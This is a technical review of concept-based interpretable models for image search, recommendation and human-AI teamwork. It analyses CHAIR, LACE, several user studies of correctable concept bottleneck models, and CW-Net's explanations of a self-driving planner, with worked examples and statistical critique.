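*WhittleSearch* (Kovashka, Parikh and Grauman, 2012) lets people describe what they want by comparing it with the images on the screen. A shopper can ask, for example, for a shoe that is more formal than one of those displayed. For each attribute m, the program computes a strength r_m(x) = w_m · x from the image's visual features x. It learns the weights w_m from crowdworkers' judgments of which image in a pair shows more of the attribute. It then ranks the images by how many of the shopper's requests each one satisfies.

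Suppose the shopper wants something more formal than a shoe with a formality of 0.4 and less shiny than one with a shininess of 0.6. A shoe with a formality of 0.7 and a shininess of 0.3 satisfies both statements and scores 2. An equally formal shoe with a shininess of 0.9 scores 1. The shopper can then compare the new top results with what they have in mind and add more statements.

Kovashka and colleagues compared this with the usual kind of feedback, in which people mark whole images as similar or dissimilar to what they want. Crowdworkers compared reference images with target images that the researchers had picked. After eight statements, comparing attributes produced better rankings for shoes and faces, and about equally good ones for outdoor scenes. The researchers suspect this is because a scene attribute such as "perspective" is harder to interpret than "shininess". There were only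 16 searches per dataset, and the conditions were favourable. Each statement was the majority view of five workers, only the statements that workers had rated most obvious were used, and no worker was searching for an image they had chosen themselves.

The crowdworkers' answers are also relevant to how designers should collect concept labels. Ranking people by how much they smile contradicted 23% of the judgements about individual photographs, because the same person may smile in one picture and not in another. CUB's species-level labels have the same problem when a concept varies within a bird species. Workers agreed somewhat more when they compared two images than when they rated one image on a three-point scale. Majority votes from two halves of the group differed in 17% of the comparisons and 22% of the ratings.

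Later systems give the program or the user more control. In Kovashka and Grauman's *Attribute Pivots for Guiding Relevance Feedback in Image Search* (2013), the program chooses which comparison to ask the user about, based on how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty. Their *Interactive Image Search with Attribute-based Guidance and Personalization* also trains attribute models for individual users, because people may disagree on whether an attribute is present. *Image Search With Text Feedback by Visiolinguistic Attention Learning* (2020) replaces the fixed attributes with free text, such as a request for a similar dress in pink instead of black.

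Shoppers using WhittleSearch describe the image they want through comparisons, but these don't correct the program's estimates of any image's attributes. If the program overestimates how formal a running shoe is, that shoe can stay near the top of the results however many times the shopper asks for something formal. With a CBM, a person can correct the program's estimate of the shoe's formality directly.

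### Moving the embedding with a correction

The simplest way to make a CBM's search correctable is to take the embedding from a point after the concepts. Balloli and colleagues tried this first, adding a layer between the concept scores and the label and searching with its output. Corrections could then affect the embedding, but even without corrections this version, called CBM-Extend, found far fewer correct images than an ordinary network. Balloli and colleagues think the extra layer made the model generalise poorly to new images. Another likely reason is that the new embedding could contain only information from the concept scores.

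Their main design, CHAIR, therefore keeps the original embedding and adds the concepts to it:

z′ = z + ω(c)

Here c is the list of concept scores that the network predicts from z, and ω is a linear layer that projects this list to a vector of the same length as z. Both the search and the label classifier use the edited embedding z′.

Because ω is linear, each concept j has a fixed direction w_j in the embedding space. Changing its score from c_j to ĉ_j moves the edited embedding by

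(ĉ_j − c_j) × w_j

For example, a query might have the edited embedding (1, 0), with a correct match in the gallery at (0.6, 0.8) and an incorrect one at (0.9, 0.44). Both gallery vectors already include their own concepts. The similarities are 0.60 and 0.90, so the incorrect match ranks first. A person notices that the model has missed the bird's white throat and changes that concept's score from 0 to 1. If the direction for "white throat" is (0, 1), the query moves to (1, 1). The similarities become 0.99 and 0.95, so the correct match now ranks first.

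The correction also has to be large enough. The table includes a smaller one that raises the score from 0 to only 0.5.

| Query after correction | Similarity to correct match | Similarity to incorrect match |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), no correction | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| (1, 0.5), score raised to 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1), score raised to 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The smaller correction moves the query towards both images but still ranks the incorrect one higher. The correct image ranks higher only when the score exceeds about 0.83. The value used for "present" can therefore affect whether a true correction improves the search. CHAIR uses the percentile values that Koh and colleagues introduced for classification.

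### The two stages of training

In the first stage, CHAIR learns from labelled images with the same concept loss and task loss as an ordinary CBM. Balloli and colleagues trained both a joint and a sequential version. Neither loss compares images with each other, although CHAIR is meant for image retrieval. The team relies on earlier evidence that embeddings from classification also work well for retrieval.

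After this stage, the projection ω has been trained only on the model's own concept scores. The second stage prepares it for corrections. Balloli and colleagues freeze the encoder and the concept predictor, and in the sequential version they also reset ω. At each step they draw a random share between 0 and 100%, pick that share of the concepts at random, and replace their scores with the values for the true labels. A share of 25%, for example, means replacing the scores of 28 of the 112 bird concepts. They then train only the projection and the classifier, using the task loss. Because the rest is frozen, the model's concept scores don't change during this stage, so the values for "present" and "absent" stay valid.

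The varying share is meant to represent people with different levels of expertise. A real beginner, however, would know the easy concepts and miss the hard ones. In the random version, the person is equally likely to know beak shape or throat colour.

### Results on unfamiliar birds

Balloli and colleagues trained CHAIR on photographs of 100 CUB species and had it search photographs of the other 100. As in the ranger's problem, the network was never trained to name the animals in the gallery.

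Before any corrections, CHAIR's Recall@k for lists of one, five and ten images was 15 to 20% higher than that of the standard network and the ordinary CBM. The ordinary CBM did slightly worse than the standard network. Adding concepts to the embedding therefore seems to help even when nobody corrects them. Some of the gain may come from the concept labels rather than this design, since such labels also helped the network that Koh and colleagues trained without a bottleneck. A network of that kind would have been a useful comparison.

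In the first correction test, the experimenters replaced a random share of the concepts in every query and every gallery image with their true values. Recall rose with the share, and Recall@10 was nearly perfect once all the concepts were correct. The second stage of training improved recall by 5 to 25% when the share was below about 80%, but helped less when nearly all the concepts were corrected.

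Correcting a whole gallery of 5,900 photographs, with 112 concepts each, would take about 660,000 judgements. Balloli and colleagues therefore varied the corrections to queries and gallery images separately. Any amount of correction to the queries improved RecallAccuracy@10, even with an uncorrected gallery. This is their most practical result, because someone looking for one bird can check the concepts in one photograph.

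The improvement is an average, and a true correction could still make an individual search worse. Mistakes that a model makes consistently do little harm in a search until someone corrects them in only the query or only the matching image. In the example above, suppose the model had also missed the white throat in the correct match, placing that image at (0.6, −0.2) instead of (0.6, 0.8). Before the correction, its similarity to the query is 0.95, higher than the incorrect match's 0.90, because the model made the same mistake on it and the query. Correcting only the query lowers the correct match's similarity to 0.45 and raises the incorrect match's to 0.95.

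Balloli and colleagues also compared how accurately CHAIR and the best ordinary CBM classified images when all concepts were corrected. CHAIR was more accurate on birds and on CelebA, the dataset of celebrity photographs. Someone who needs both to label images and to search them would therefore not have to accept less accurate labels.

### Does the experiment demonstrate complementarity?

The experiment by Balloli and colleagues shows that the model does better with correct concepts than without them. They conclude that their method achieves complementarity, but that would require the person and the model together to do better than either alone, and no people took part in the experiment. They list human studies as future work.

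The experiment also doesn't measure how well the person would do alone, for example in a search that uses only the concepts the person supplied and ignores the network. ElephantBook's test did include this comparison. Codes alone did better than outlines alone, and combining them did better than either. This is better evidence of complementarity, although the test covered a few dozen elephants and measured the ranked list, not the ranger's final choice.

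The missing comparison could change how we interpret the near-perfect recall for birds. Balloli and colleagues don't state whether their concept labels for retrieval describe the species or the individual photograph, so what follows is an inference. They use the standard 112 concepts and, for classification, follow the set-up of Koh and colleagues, which gives all photographs of a species the same labels. If the same holds for retrieval, correcting every concept gives every photograph of a species the same list c, and therefore the same ω(c). The lists must also differ between species, since Shin and colleagues could reduce the classification error to zero with them. A program could then find every correct image by comparing the lists, without processing the photographs.

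This effect can be strong enough to outweigh everything the encoder found in the images. Suppose two photographs of one species have embeddings z of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their similarity is 0. If the corrected concepts add (3, 3) to both, they become (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a similarity of 0.96. A photograph of another species that looks exactly like the first also has z at (1, 0). If that species' concepts add (3, −3), it moves to (4, −3), and its similarity to the first photograph falls from 1 to 0.28. In that case, the search finds the right species because the labels have already identified it.

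The names of the concepts would hardly matter either. If each species had an arbitrary code of 112 zeros and ones, photographs with the same code would still move together. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) controls for a related problem in classification by strengthening the concepts that an image's labels list as present, then repeating this with the labels assigned to the wrong concepts. The benefit depended on the correct assignment. This control would be too weak for a search if every image received the same reassignment, because each species would still have its own code.

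With partial corrections, the simulated person supplies less of this code, so the encoder can contribute more. But most of the simulated "corrections" probably replace scores that would already round to the correct answer. If CHAIR gets as few concepts wrong as the bird models of Koh and colleagues, correcting a random tenth of the concepts would fix, on average, only one mistake for every three photographs. CHAIR surely makes more mistakes on unfamiliar species, but part of the gain may still come from giving photographs of the same species identical scores rather than from fixing errors. Rounding the model's own scores to "present" or "absent" would show how much rounding alone contributes.

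The task also differs from the ranger's. All the elephants belong to one species, so species-level concepts would shift every photograph by the same amount and could not distinguish one elephant from another. A search for individuals needs concepts that differ between them, such as the tears and holes recorded in SEEK. It must also detect when an animal is not in the gallery, which Recall@k does not measure.

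### Evidence that a correction leaves in place

CHAIR keeps the original embedding z as a side channel. This is useful when two animals match on every concept, because z can still distinguish them by coat pattern. But the person can't see what z contains, and CHAIR adds a corrected concept to z rather than replacing z.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested how much of a search's success could come from something other than the animal's own markings. They released masks for about 457,000 images in 34 datasets that separate the animal from its surroundings. They then ran the same search on the full images, on the animals alone, and on images that kept only a shortcut, either the background with the animal's texture removed or the animal's outline. They don't count the outline as a shortcut for species such as whales that people identify by shape. The share of the full image's signal that the shortcut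 recovers is

SSI = min(1, (R_shortcut − R_rand) / (R_full − R_rand))

where each R is the percentage of queries for which the search finds the right individual. The table shows results for DINOv3, a general-purpose image network without special training on these animals. The last column follows from the formula.

| Dataset | Full image | Animal only | Shortcut only | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras (StripeSpotter) | 82.1% | 81.6% | 3.2% | 0.00 |
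| Sea turtles | 59.0% | 57.3% | 18.8% | 0.31 |
| Brown bear heads | 99.0% | 98.7% | 72.4% | 0.73 |
| Lynx | 68.1% | 55.7% | 56.6% | 0.83 |
| Saimaa seals | 46.6% | 24.4% | 39.1% | 0.84 |

More individual seals could be identified from the shortcut than from the animal itself. Upadhyay and colleagues treat a high SSI as a warning that the dataset contains clues other than the animal, which may disappear when the same animal turns up somewhere else. A high SSI doesn't prove that a model ignores the animal. The bears, for instance, were almost as easy to identify from the animal alone as from the full image.

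A person using CHAIR could correct every concept in a seal photograph and still leave clues such as the ice behind the seal in z. If the top results resemble the query mainly because of that ice, the corrected concepts have to outweigh the resemblance. Searching with the animal alone would exclude the background, but not clues in the animal's outline.

Some concepts may already have directions in the embeddings that researchers use to identify animals. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) examined a DINOv3 network they had fine-tuned to tell gorillas apart. Its training included no labels for sex or age, but linear directions in its embeddings could predict both in held-out gorillas, with a ROC-AUC of up to 0.91. These directions existed before fine-tuning, which only moved them to other parts of the network. This makes it more plausible that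 shifting an embedding along one of them could represent a corrected concept in a search for individuals. But predicting a gorilla's sex from an embedding doesn't establish that shifting the embedding in that direction would find the right gorilla.

As of 2026, no published study appears to have tested image search in which people correct the model's concepts. Recent work on animal identification examines what embeddings contain, and the evidence for CHAIR still comes from stored labels.

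### Editing a profile of interests

The closest test with people involved text recommendations. *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) adapted the concept bottleneck to a recommender called LACE. Its concepts describe a reader's interests, and its output is a ranked list of documents. A scientist who has read several papers on bird migration and image recognition might see those two topics in their profile. They can mark a topic as wanted or unwanted, rename it, delete it or add another.

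LACE builds the profile from the sentences in documents the reader has chosen before. It takes the concepts whose embeddings are closest to those sentences from a large stock, then assigns each sentence mainly to the concepts it fits. Each concept i gets a personal value, which is a weighted average of the sentence embeddings s_j:

V_i = Σ_j Q_ji s_j / Σ_j Q_ji

where Q_ji is the weight with which sentence j belongs to concept i. If two sentences belong to "bird migration" with weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the value is 0.75 times the first embedding plus 0.25 times the second. The same concept can therefore have different values for an ornithologist and an airport planner. LACE ranks new documents by how closely their sentences match these values.

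An edit affects the ranking because the values depend on the concepts. When the reader renames a topic, its embedding changes, and LACE reassigns the sentences and computes new values. In CHAIR's terms, LACE has no separate z that keeps its old value after a correction. It still uses the detailed content of the documents, but groups that content under concepts that the reader can switch off.

Furby and colleagues report a user study in which participants edited their profiles and improved recommendation accuracy by 20 to 47% over the initial concept values. This supports the idea that people can steer a ranking through named concepts, but it is weaker evidence for image search, because readers are the best judges of their own interests. Someone who removes "image recognition" from their profile is very unlikely to be wrong about it, whereas a ranger can easily misjudge an elephant's age.

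*CLEAR* (2026) describes a similar idea in a recommender already in public use. Interests the user has edited take lasting precedence over those the system infers, so the user doesn't have to repeat a correction. Changing a visible profile is not enough, because a recommender first gathers candidate items, then ranks them and decides where to place them. Randomised tests indicated that all of these steps affect whether adding an interest changes what the user sees.

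An edit should also leave unrelated preferences alone. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) reports a test of this on written profiles of shoppers at the clothing retailer H&M. Two language models judged whether the rest of each profile kept its meaning after an edit added or removed a colour or a type of clothing. For every kind of edit, both models judged that the meaning was kept in at least 98% of cases. They compared only the profiles, so an edit that passed could still have changed unrelated recommendations.

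## What people achieve with these models

Koh and colleagues hoped that a radiologist and a CBM would do better together than either would alone, but for years researchers tested the idea only with simulated corrections. Furby and colleagues describe their two 2025 experiments as the first to study how people interact with a CBM while sharing a task with it. In 2026, Bogani and colleagues ran two larger experiments, with 705 participants and almost 7,000 answers.

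The experiments measured four things. Accuracy is how often a person's final answer is right. Reliance is how often the person goes along with the model's answer, which helps only when that answer is right. Confidence is how sure people are of their own answers, and trust is how well they think of the model. One measure can rise while another falls. For example, someone who notices that a model has missed obvious stripes may trust it less and therefore name the bird correctly.

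### Four levels of support

Bogani and colleagues ran two experiments in which each participant classified ten items. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged whether each photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. The researchers deliberately chose contrasting tasks. Most people know emails well but may disagree about whether one has an "operational tone". Few can tell the sparrows apart, though most can see whether a chest is striped. Two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts and agreed on 90% of the labels for the birds and 74% for the emails.

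Chance decided how much support a participant got:

- The no-help group saw only the email or photograph.
- The answer-only group also saw the model's answer.
- The fixed-concepts group saw the answer and six concepts, each in a box that was blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't.
- The correctable-concepts group saw the same boxes and could click them to switch a concept on or off, after which the model updated its answer.

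The researchers used six concepts, far fewer than the 112 usually used for birds, to avoid overloading people. They chose three concepts that pointed to each class.

Each box had a score between −1 and 1. Clicking a grey box set its score to 1, clicking a blue one set it to −1, and a second click restored the original score. If "striped chest" had a score of −0.5, switching it on raised the weighted sum by 1.5 times that concept's weight. Participants saw the colour of each box but not its score, so they could not always work out the model's answer from the display. The instructions warned that two emails with identical boxes could get different answers.

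Each participant got eight items that the model classified correctly and two that it got wrong, which fixed the model's accuracy at 80%. That is close to the bird model's test accuracy of 81.4%, but well below the email model's 92.3%. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were right. The five most accurate people in each group earned a bonus of £5.

### Accuracy in the four groups

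The table shows how often participants were right. The last two columns split the results by whether the model classified the sparrow correctly. The three approximate figures are calculated from the other columns and could be off by up to five points because of rounding.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
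| Answer only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Correctable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

On emails, the answer alone (p = 0.043), fixed concepts (p < 0.001) and correctable concepts (p = 0.002) all gave significantly better results than no help. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the help had no effect. On sparrows, fixed concepts (p = 0.016) and correctable concepts (p = 0.005) gave significantly better results than no help, but the answer alone did not (p = 0.51).

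The three groups that had help did not differ significantly from one another in either experiment. For the sparrows, the gap between correctable concepts and the answer alone was four points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.64). Only the concept groups were significantly better than the unaided group, but this does not show that concepts help more than the answer alone, because it does not compare the two directly.

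Two features of the sparrow experiment complicate the comparison with unaided participants. The researchers excluded 196 people who failed an attention check, 130 of them from the no-help group and only nine from the correctable-concepts group. Those who remained in the no-help group were probably more attentive than average, which would make the help look less useful than it was. To replace the excluded participants, the researchers assigned the last 151 recruits to particular groups instead of at random, but the results were the same for the first 400 alone.

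The email instructions could have had the opposite effect. They included, for the two concept groups, a list of the six cues with an explanation of each and the class it pointed to. Someone who has just read that deadlines and warnings are typical of fraud may do better even if the model's boxes don't help them. A group that got the list without the model would have shown how much the list alone helped.

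### What people do when the model is wrong

Participants who saw only the model's answer did better than people without help on the sparrows it classified correctly, but apparently worse on those it misclassified, where their accuracy was about 55% compared with about 69%. Adding fixed concepts improved accuracy further when the model was right, but apparently did not help when it was wrong. Participants who could correct the concepts did somewhat better on the misclassified birds, at 60%, but still worse than people working alone.

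The improvements were statistically significant only where the model was right. Each participant saw two misclassified sparrows from a pool of four, so the figures for those birds are rough.

With emails, by contrast, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer (p = 0.047). It isn't clear why the same boxes helped people catch the model's mistakes in emails but not in photographs. Perhaps people who already find an email suspicious take an obviously wrong box as confirmation, while few have similar doubts about a photograph of a sparrow. The choice of items could also explain the difference, since there were only six misclassified emails and four misclassified sparrows.

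Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that giving people more control over a model does not necessarily make them more critical of it. According to Furby and colleagues, participants in the study labelled images with help from either a model whose predictions were fixed or one they could direct to particular parts of the image. Accuracy was 73.57% with the fixed predictions and 72.68% with the interactive ones. Participants often agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong.

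### Who used the controls

Participants who could correct concepts did so selectively. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. With emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. Most concepts were right to begin with, so at these rates a sparrow with one wrong concept out of six would get an average of 0.33 corrections and 0.25 changes to concepts that were already right. Some of those changes were probably experiments to see how the model's answer would change.

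Participants left two thirds of the wrong sparrow concepts uncorrected, partly because 30 of the 86 people in this group never clicked a box. If those 30 saw about as many errors as everyone else, the other participants corrected roughly half of the wrong concepts they saw. In the email experiment, 31 of the 87 participants never clicked a box either, although the instructions had asked them to adjust any box they disagreed with, even if they accepted the model's answer.

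Participants were right about 88% of the sparrows where they clicked at least once, compared with 79% where they didn't (p < 0.001). On emails, their accuracy was about the same with clicks (82%) as without (83%). Leaving out everyone who never clicked raised the correctable-concepts group's accuracy on sparrows from 83% to 86%. The improvement over the answer-only group's 79% was then barely significant (p = 0.049).

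This last comparison is the main evidence that corrections help people more than a bare answer, but people who click may simply be more motivated. If so, leaving out those who never clicked removes less motivated people from that group but not from the answer-only group, which had nothing to click. Judging by the figures, the 30 people who never clicked were right about 77% of the time, close to the answer-only group's 79%. That is consistent with a real benefit from clicking, but also with a difference in effort.

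Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the self-selection but doubt that it explains everything, because excluding the same kind of participant made no comparable difference with emails. Their tables weaken this argument a little, because the email results moved in the same direction. After the exclusion, the odds of a right answer with correctable concepts rose from 1.65 to 2.04 times the odds with no help, though the improvement over the answer-only group was not significant.

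Because people were assigned to groups at random, it is fairer to judge the controls by comparing everyone who had them with everyone who saw the same concepts but couldn't change them. The difference was one percentage point for sparrows and none for emails. If the controls did nothing for the third of people who ignored them, they helped the others by about 1.5 points on sparrows. A larger study might find a larger benefit, but so far most of the measured benefit comes from seeing the model's answer and concepts, and little comes from being able to correct the concepts.

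### Comparing the team with the model

Both concept groups achieved complementarity in both experiments, but they outperformed the model by only two or three points, and the reported tests don't cover that difference.

The three-point lead is uncertain. The correctable-concepts group gave 860 answers about sparrows. If these were independent, the standard error would be roughly 1.3 points, and the lead would be a little more than two standard errors. But the answers aren't independent, because they all concern the same 20 photographs. A different set of four misclassified birds might have been harder to spot and eliminated the lead.

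The result also depends on how often the model is wrong. Let e be the model's error rate, r the share of items that people get right when the model is right, and w the share they get right when it is wrong. The team's accuracy is (1 − e)r + ew, which is higher than the model's 1 − e only if

e > (1 − r) / (1 − r + w)

For sparrows with correctable concepts, the team correctly identified 89% of the birds the model got right (r) and 60% of the birds it got wrong (w). At those rates, the team is more accurate than the model alone only if the model is wrong on more than about 15% of the birds. Below that, people lose more by overruling right answers than they gain by catching mistakes.

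For emails with fixed concepts, r was about 0.87 and w was 0.68, so the break-even error rate was 16%. The email model was wrong on only 7.7% of its full test set. If people behaved the same way there, the team would be right on about 85% of the emails and the model alone on 92%. The team would probably do better in practice, since the researchers had deliberately included difficult emails, and people may overrule a model less often once they notice that it is usually right. Still, an email provider with this model would have no reason to expect that showing users the concepts would improve accuracy.

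### Dermatologists with a second opinion

Furby and colleagues tested whether specialists benefit from using a concept bottleneck model. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each classified ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts from the SkinCon collection. All participants could change its concept scores with sliders, and half also saw saliency maps.

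The model was right on 70% of the photographs and the specialists who used it on 78.3%. The specialists recognised 88.3% of the melanomas but only 68.3% of the harmless growths. Nobody diagnosed the photographs without the model, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. The specialists may well have reached 78% on their own. No group saw only the model's answer, or saw the concepts without being able to change them, so the experiment also can't separate the effect of the corrections from that of the concepts.

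The seven participants who made corrections were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the five who made none. Participants with saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for those without, but with six people in each group the difference could be chance (p = 0.09). Two participants made almost 60 of the 93 corrections. Only 14 corrections changed the model's answer.

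Furby and colleagues used agreement with the model, which was right on 70% of photographs, as a sign of trust. On photographs where participants made no corrections, they agreed with 81.8% of the model's answers, which the researchers took as a sign of too much trust. Where participants did make corrections, they had agreed with 65.6% of its original answers. Because this is close to the model's accuracy, the researchers concluded that corrections helped people adjust their trust.

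The figures don't really support this. Two people can agree because they see the same evidence, not because one relies on the other. Someone who already disagrees with a diagnosis also has more reason to change the concepts, so disagreement may lead to corrections rather than the other way round. An agreement rate of 70% also doesn't show that trust is well placed. If a model gets seven out of ten cases right, a doctor could reach that rate by accepting four of the right answers and all three of the wrong ones.

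The researchers also report that participants' agreement with the model rose by almost 13 percentage points after corrections, to 78.1%. They counted a diagnosis as agreeing if it matched any answer the model gave, before or after a correction. With only two possible diagnoses, a correction that changes the model's answer guarantees a match. The model's final answers agreed with the participants' diagnoses no more often than its original ones.

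### Blackjack players

The other experiment by Furby and colleagues compared more groups and had 104 players, mostly university staff and students. Each person played 15 games of Blackjack, the first without help and the rest with a CBM that suggested moves. Its concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total in the player's hand and the dealer's first card. A move counted as right if it followed a standard strategy guide, whether or not the player won.

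Half the players used an accurate model, which suggested the right move 98.9% of the time. The other half used one trained on cards with differently drawn aces and sevens, which was right 81.3% of the time. When the researchers compare these models with their players, they give the task accuracies as 99.8% and 96.4%, but those are the concept accuracies. The mistake matters for the inaccurate model, because its players agreed with 74.6% of its suggestions. That would suggest strong distrust of a model that is right 96% of the time, but much less distrust of one that is right 81% of the time.

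The table shows how often players made the right move. Thirteen players used each combination of model and display. Where players could make corrections, the table shows separate results for those who did and those who didn't.

| Display | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and fixed concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Correctable concepts, none corrected | 86.6% | 75.7% |
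| Correctable concepts, some corrected | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| With saliency maps, none corrected | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| With saliency maps, some corrected | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Fixed concepts led to significantly better play than the suggested move alone (p = 0.042). Players who made corrections did not play significantly better overall than the rest (p = 0.20 or 0.27, depending on the comparison group). In the table, corrections appear to help with the inaccurate model but not with the accurate one. This makes sense, because the accurate model gets 99.8% of the concepts right, which leaves almost nothing to correct. But the differences are very uncertain, with 13 people in a group and fewer after the split.

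Furby and colleagues mention a trend towards higher accuracy among players who made corrections, but their summary gives an average accuracy of 83.3% for these players and 84.7% for the others. The two figures are probably swapped. The four groups of players who made corrections averaged between 83.4% and 86.6%, so their overall average can't be 83.3%.

On moves where players corrected concepts, their agreement with the model rose from 76.7% for its first suggestions to 83.3% for its last. Furby and colleagues see a risk of misplaced trust, because the additional agreement did not make play significantly better. Players may instead have been looking for confirmation, moving the sliders until the model suggested what they already wanted to do. That would raise agreement without changing their decisions.

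As with the sparrows, many people did not use the controls. Of the 52 players who could correct concepts, 23 did so, on about 60 moves in 728 games. They made fewer corrections over time, except on moves where the model had a concept wrong. They kept making about two corrections on each of those moves, which suggests that they were still paying attention.

Bogani and colleagues criticise the sliders because it is unclear what a value of 0.6 means for a concept such as "the dealer's card is worth ten". They also object that everyone had the model's help in every game after the first. Players got 74.4% of their moves right in the first game, but they also had the least practice then, so the later improvement can't all be credited to the model.

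### Better concepts without better answers

The dermatologists generally made the model's concepts more accurate, and so did the players with the inaccurate Blackjack model. But the model's answers improved only in Blackjack. On skin images, corrections at best left the answers about as accurate as before, and the answers got worse as people corrected more concepts. Furby and colleagues suspect that people and the model weigh the concepts differently when they decide.

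A difference in weighting could matter if people change concepts that they find important but the model hardly uses. However, once a person has entered a score, the model's formula alone determines its answer, so some of the fault must lie with the model. Simulations by Shin and colleagues support this, since the model still made many errors on skin disease even after every concept was right. A dermatologist's corrections could therefore fail too, however good they are.

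The email model had a similar limit. It classified 92.3% of the test emails correctly with its own concept scores and 93% with the true values of all six concepts. It made many mistakes on the concepts, finding only 7% of the emails that asked the recipient to open an attachment and 24% of those that asked for a reply. But correcting these mistakes would hardly have changed its accuracy, so it isn't surprising that clicking on the boxes didn't help the participants.

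A designer can check for such a limit by simulating corrections before recruiting participants. If the simulated corrections bring little gain, a study of people's corrections will mostly measure whether they enjoy using the controls.

### Confidence and trust

Concepts made little difference to how sure people were of their answers about emails. On sparrows, the median confidence on a scale from 0 to 6 was 3 without help and 4 with correctable concepts (p = 0.025). Participants called their answer a pure guess for about one sparrow in ten without help, one in 27 with fixed concepts and one in 18 with correctable ones. Bogani and colleagues compared only how sure people felt, not whether concepts made them surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, which would be more useful for a doctor or a fraud investigator to know.

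Trust in the model, measured with an eight-statement questionnaire, did not differ significantly between the groups. With the people who never clicked left out, the groups differed on the same single statement in both experiments. Participants with correctable concepts agreed less than the answer-only group that the system "can perform the task better than a novice human user". On a scale of 1 to 7, their median was 3.5 for emails and 4 for sparrows, compared with 4 and 5 in the answer-only group.

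Bogani and colleagues suggest that working with the concepts may have undermined people's trust in the model. If so, their lower trust may have been more realistic, because the model was right on 80% of the items, only slightly more than unaided novices, who were right on 73 to 76%.

Low trust does harm when it makes people reject a right answer. The researchers looked for this among the sparrows that the model had classified correctly. With fixed concepts, each additional wrong concept displayed lowered the odds that participants would answer correctly by 28%. With correctable concepts there was no such decline, possibly because people could fix the mistake and see that the model's answer stayed the same. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042), but neither effect was significant by itself, and no sparrow had more than two wrong concepts. If the finding holds up,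 it would be a reason to offer corrections even where they don't improve the model's answers.

Questionnaires about explanations can be hard to interpret. Furby and colleagues asked participants to rate how well they understood the model's explanations. Blackjack players who saw the accurate model's concepts gave an average score of 0.78 out of 1, and those who received no explanations gave 0.74. The dermatologists averaged 0.68, which the questionnaire's creators consider an ordinary result.

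### Learning from concepts

Concepts may also help by teaching people something they can use later. Bogani and colleagues describe an experiment by Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) in which people played a game alone, then with concept-based explanations, then alone again. In both games tested, the explanations helped people improve more between the two unaided rounds. Each group had only 15 people, they couldn't correct the concepts, and the explanations weren't specific to CBMs. But the experiment measured what people had learned, unlike the studies of emails, sparrows and skin images.

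People can also learn about the model itself. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) introduced CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) to explain a self-driving car's behaviour to the person behind the wheel. Many such cars use a neural network, called the planner, to decide where to go next. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, CW-Net sits in the middle of an existing planner, turns the planner's internal activity into concepts such as "close to cyclist", and makes the last part of the planner use those concepts to decide. CW-Net learned the concepts from 130 million labelled scenes.

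The researchers tested the method on a private track in a car belonging to Motional, which developed the method with MIT. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. Tomov (2026) explains in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the team removed it. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle.

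In an ordinary CBM, the user would correct this wrong concept. Here it was useful because it showed the driver what the planner was reacting to, and therefore where the car would stop again. The driver had to predict the car's behaviour, so it was more important for the concept to reflect the planner accurately than to describe the road.

In another test, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the driver took this as proof that it had detected him and reacted. CW-Net's concepts showed that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account. Its planned path would have led to a collision, and the car stopped only because a separate emergency system applied the brakes. The driver then trusted the car less and became more cautious around the cyclist, which probably improved safety. In a study that treats trust as a goal in itself, this result would have counted as a failure.

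Larger online studies used recordings of real traffic in Las Vegas. MIT News reports that CW-Net's explanations made participants significantly better at predicting what the car would do. Tomov, who works for Motional, adds that the planner's driving performance was within 1% of leading systems. The planner in these tests was an early experimental version with known gaps, so people could learn more from an explanation than they might with a finished product.

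MIT News also describes the concepts as accurate in a wide range of settings. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* is more cautious, citing classification errors in the published validation results and the project's own website, which calls CW-Net a proof of concept for one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the displayed probabilities, and a driver approaching a cyclist may not have as much time as someone sorting emails.

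### When concepts help

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when people find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people use the controls. The sparrow task met the first two conditions better than the email task, and it was the only one where clicking was associated with higher accuracy.

Difficulty here mainly reflects how people feel about the task. Without help, participants did almost equally well on emails (76%) and sparrows (73%). But across all four groups, they chose the highest confidence level for 25% of the emails and only 12% of the sparrows. Someone who feels certain about an email has little reason to study the six boxes underneath it. The dermatologists may have been in a similar position. They all considered themselves able to diagnose skin diseases from images, and they reported giving the model's predictions little weight.

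Clear concepts let people tell whether the model or their own impression is wrong. Participants changed 9% of the email concepts that matched the labels, nearly twice the rate for sparrows. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since two of the researchers disagreed on a quarter of the email concepts. If nobody can be sure whether an email conveys "time pressure", both the model's answer and a person's correction are debatable.

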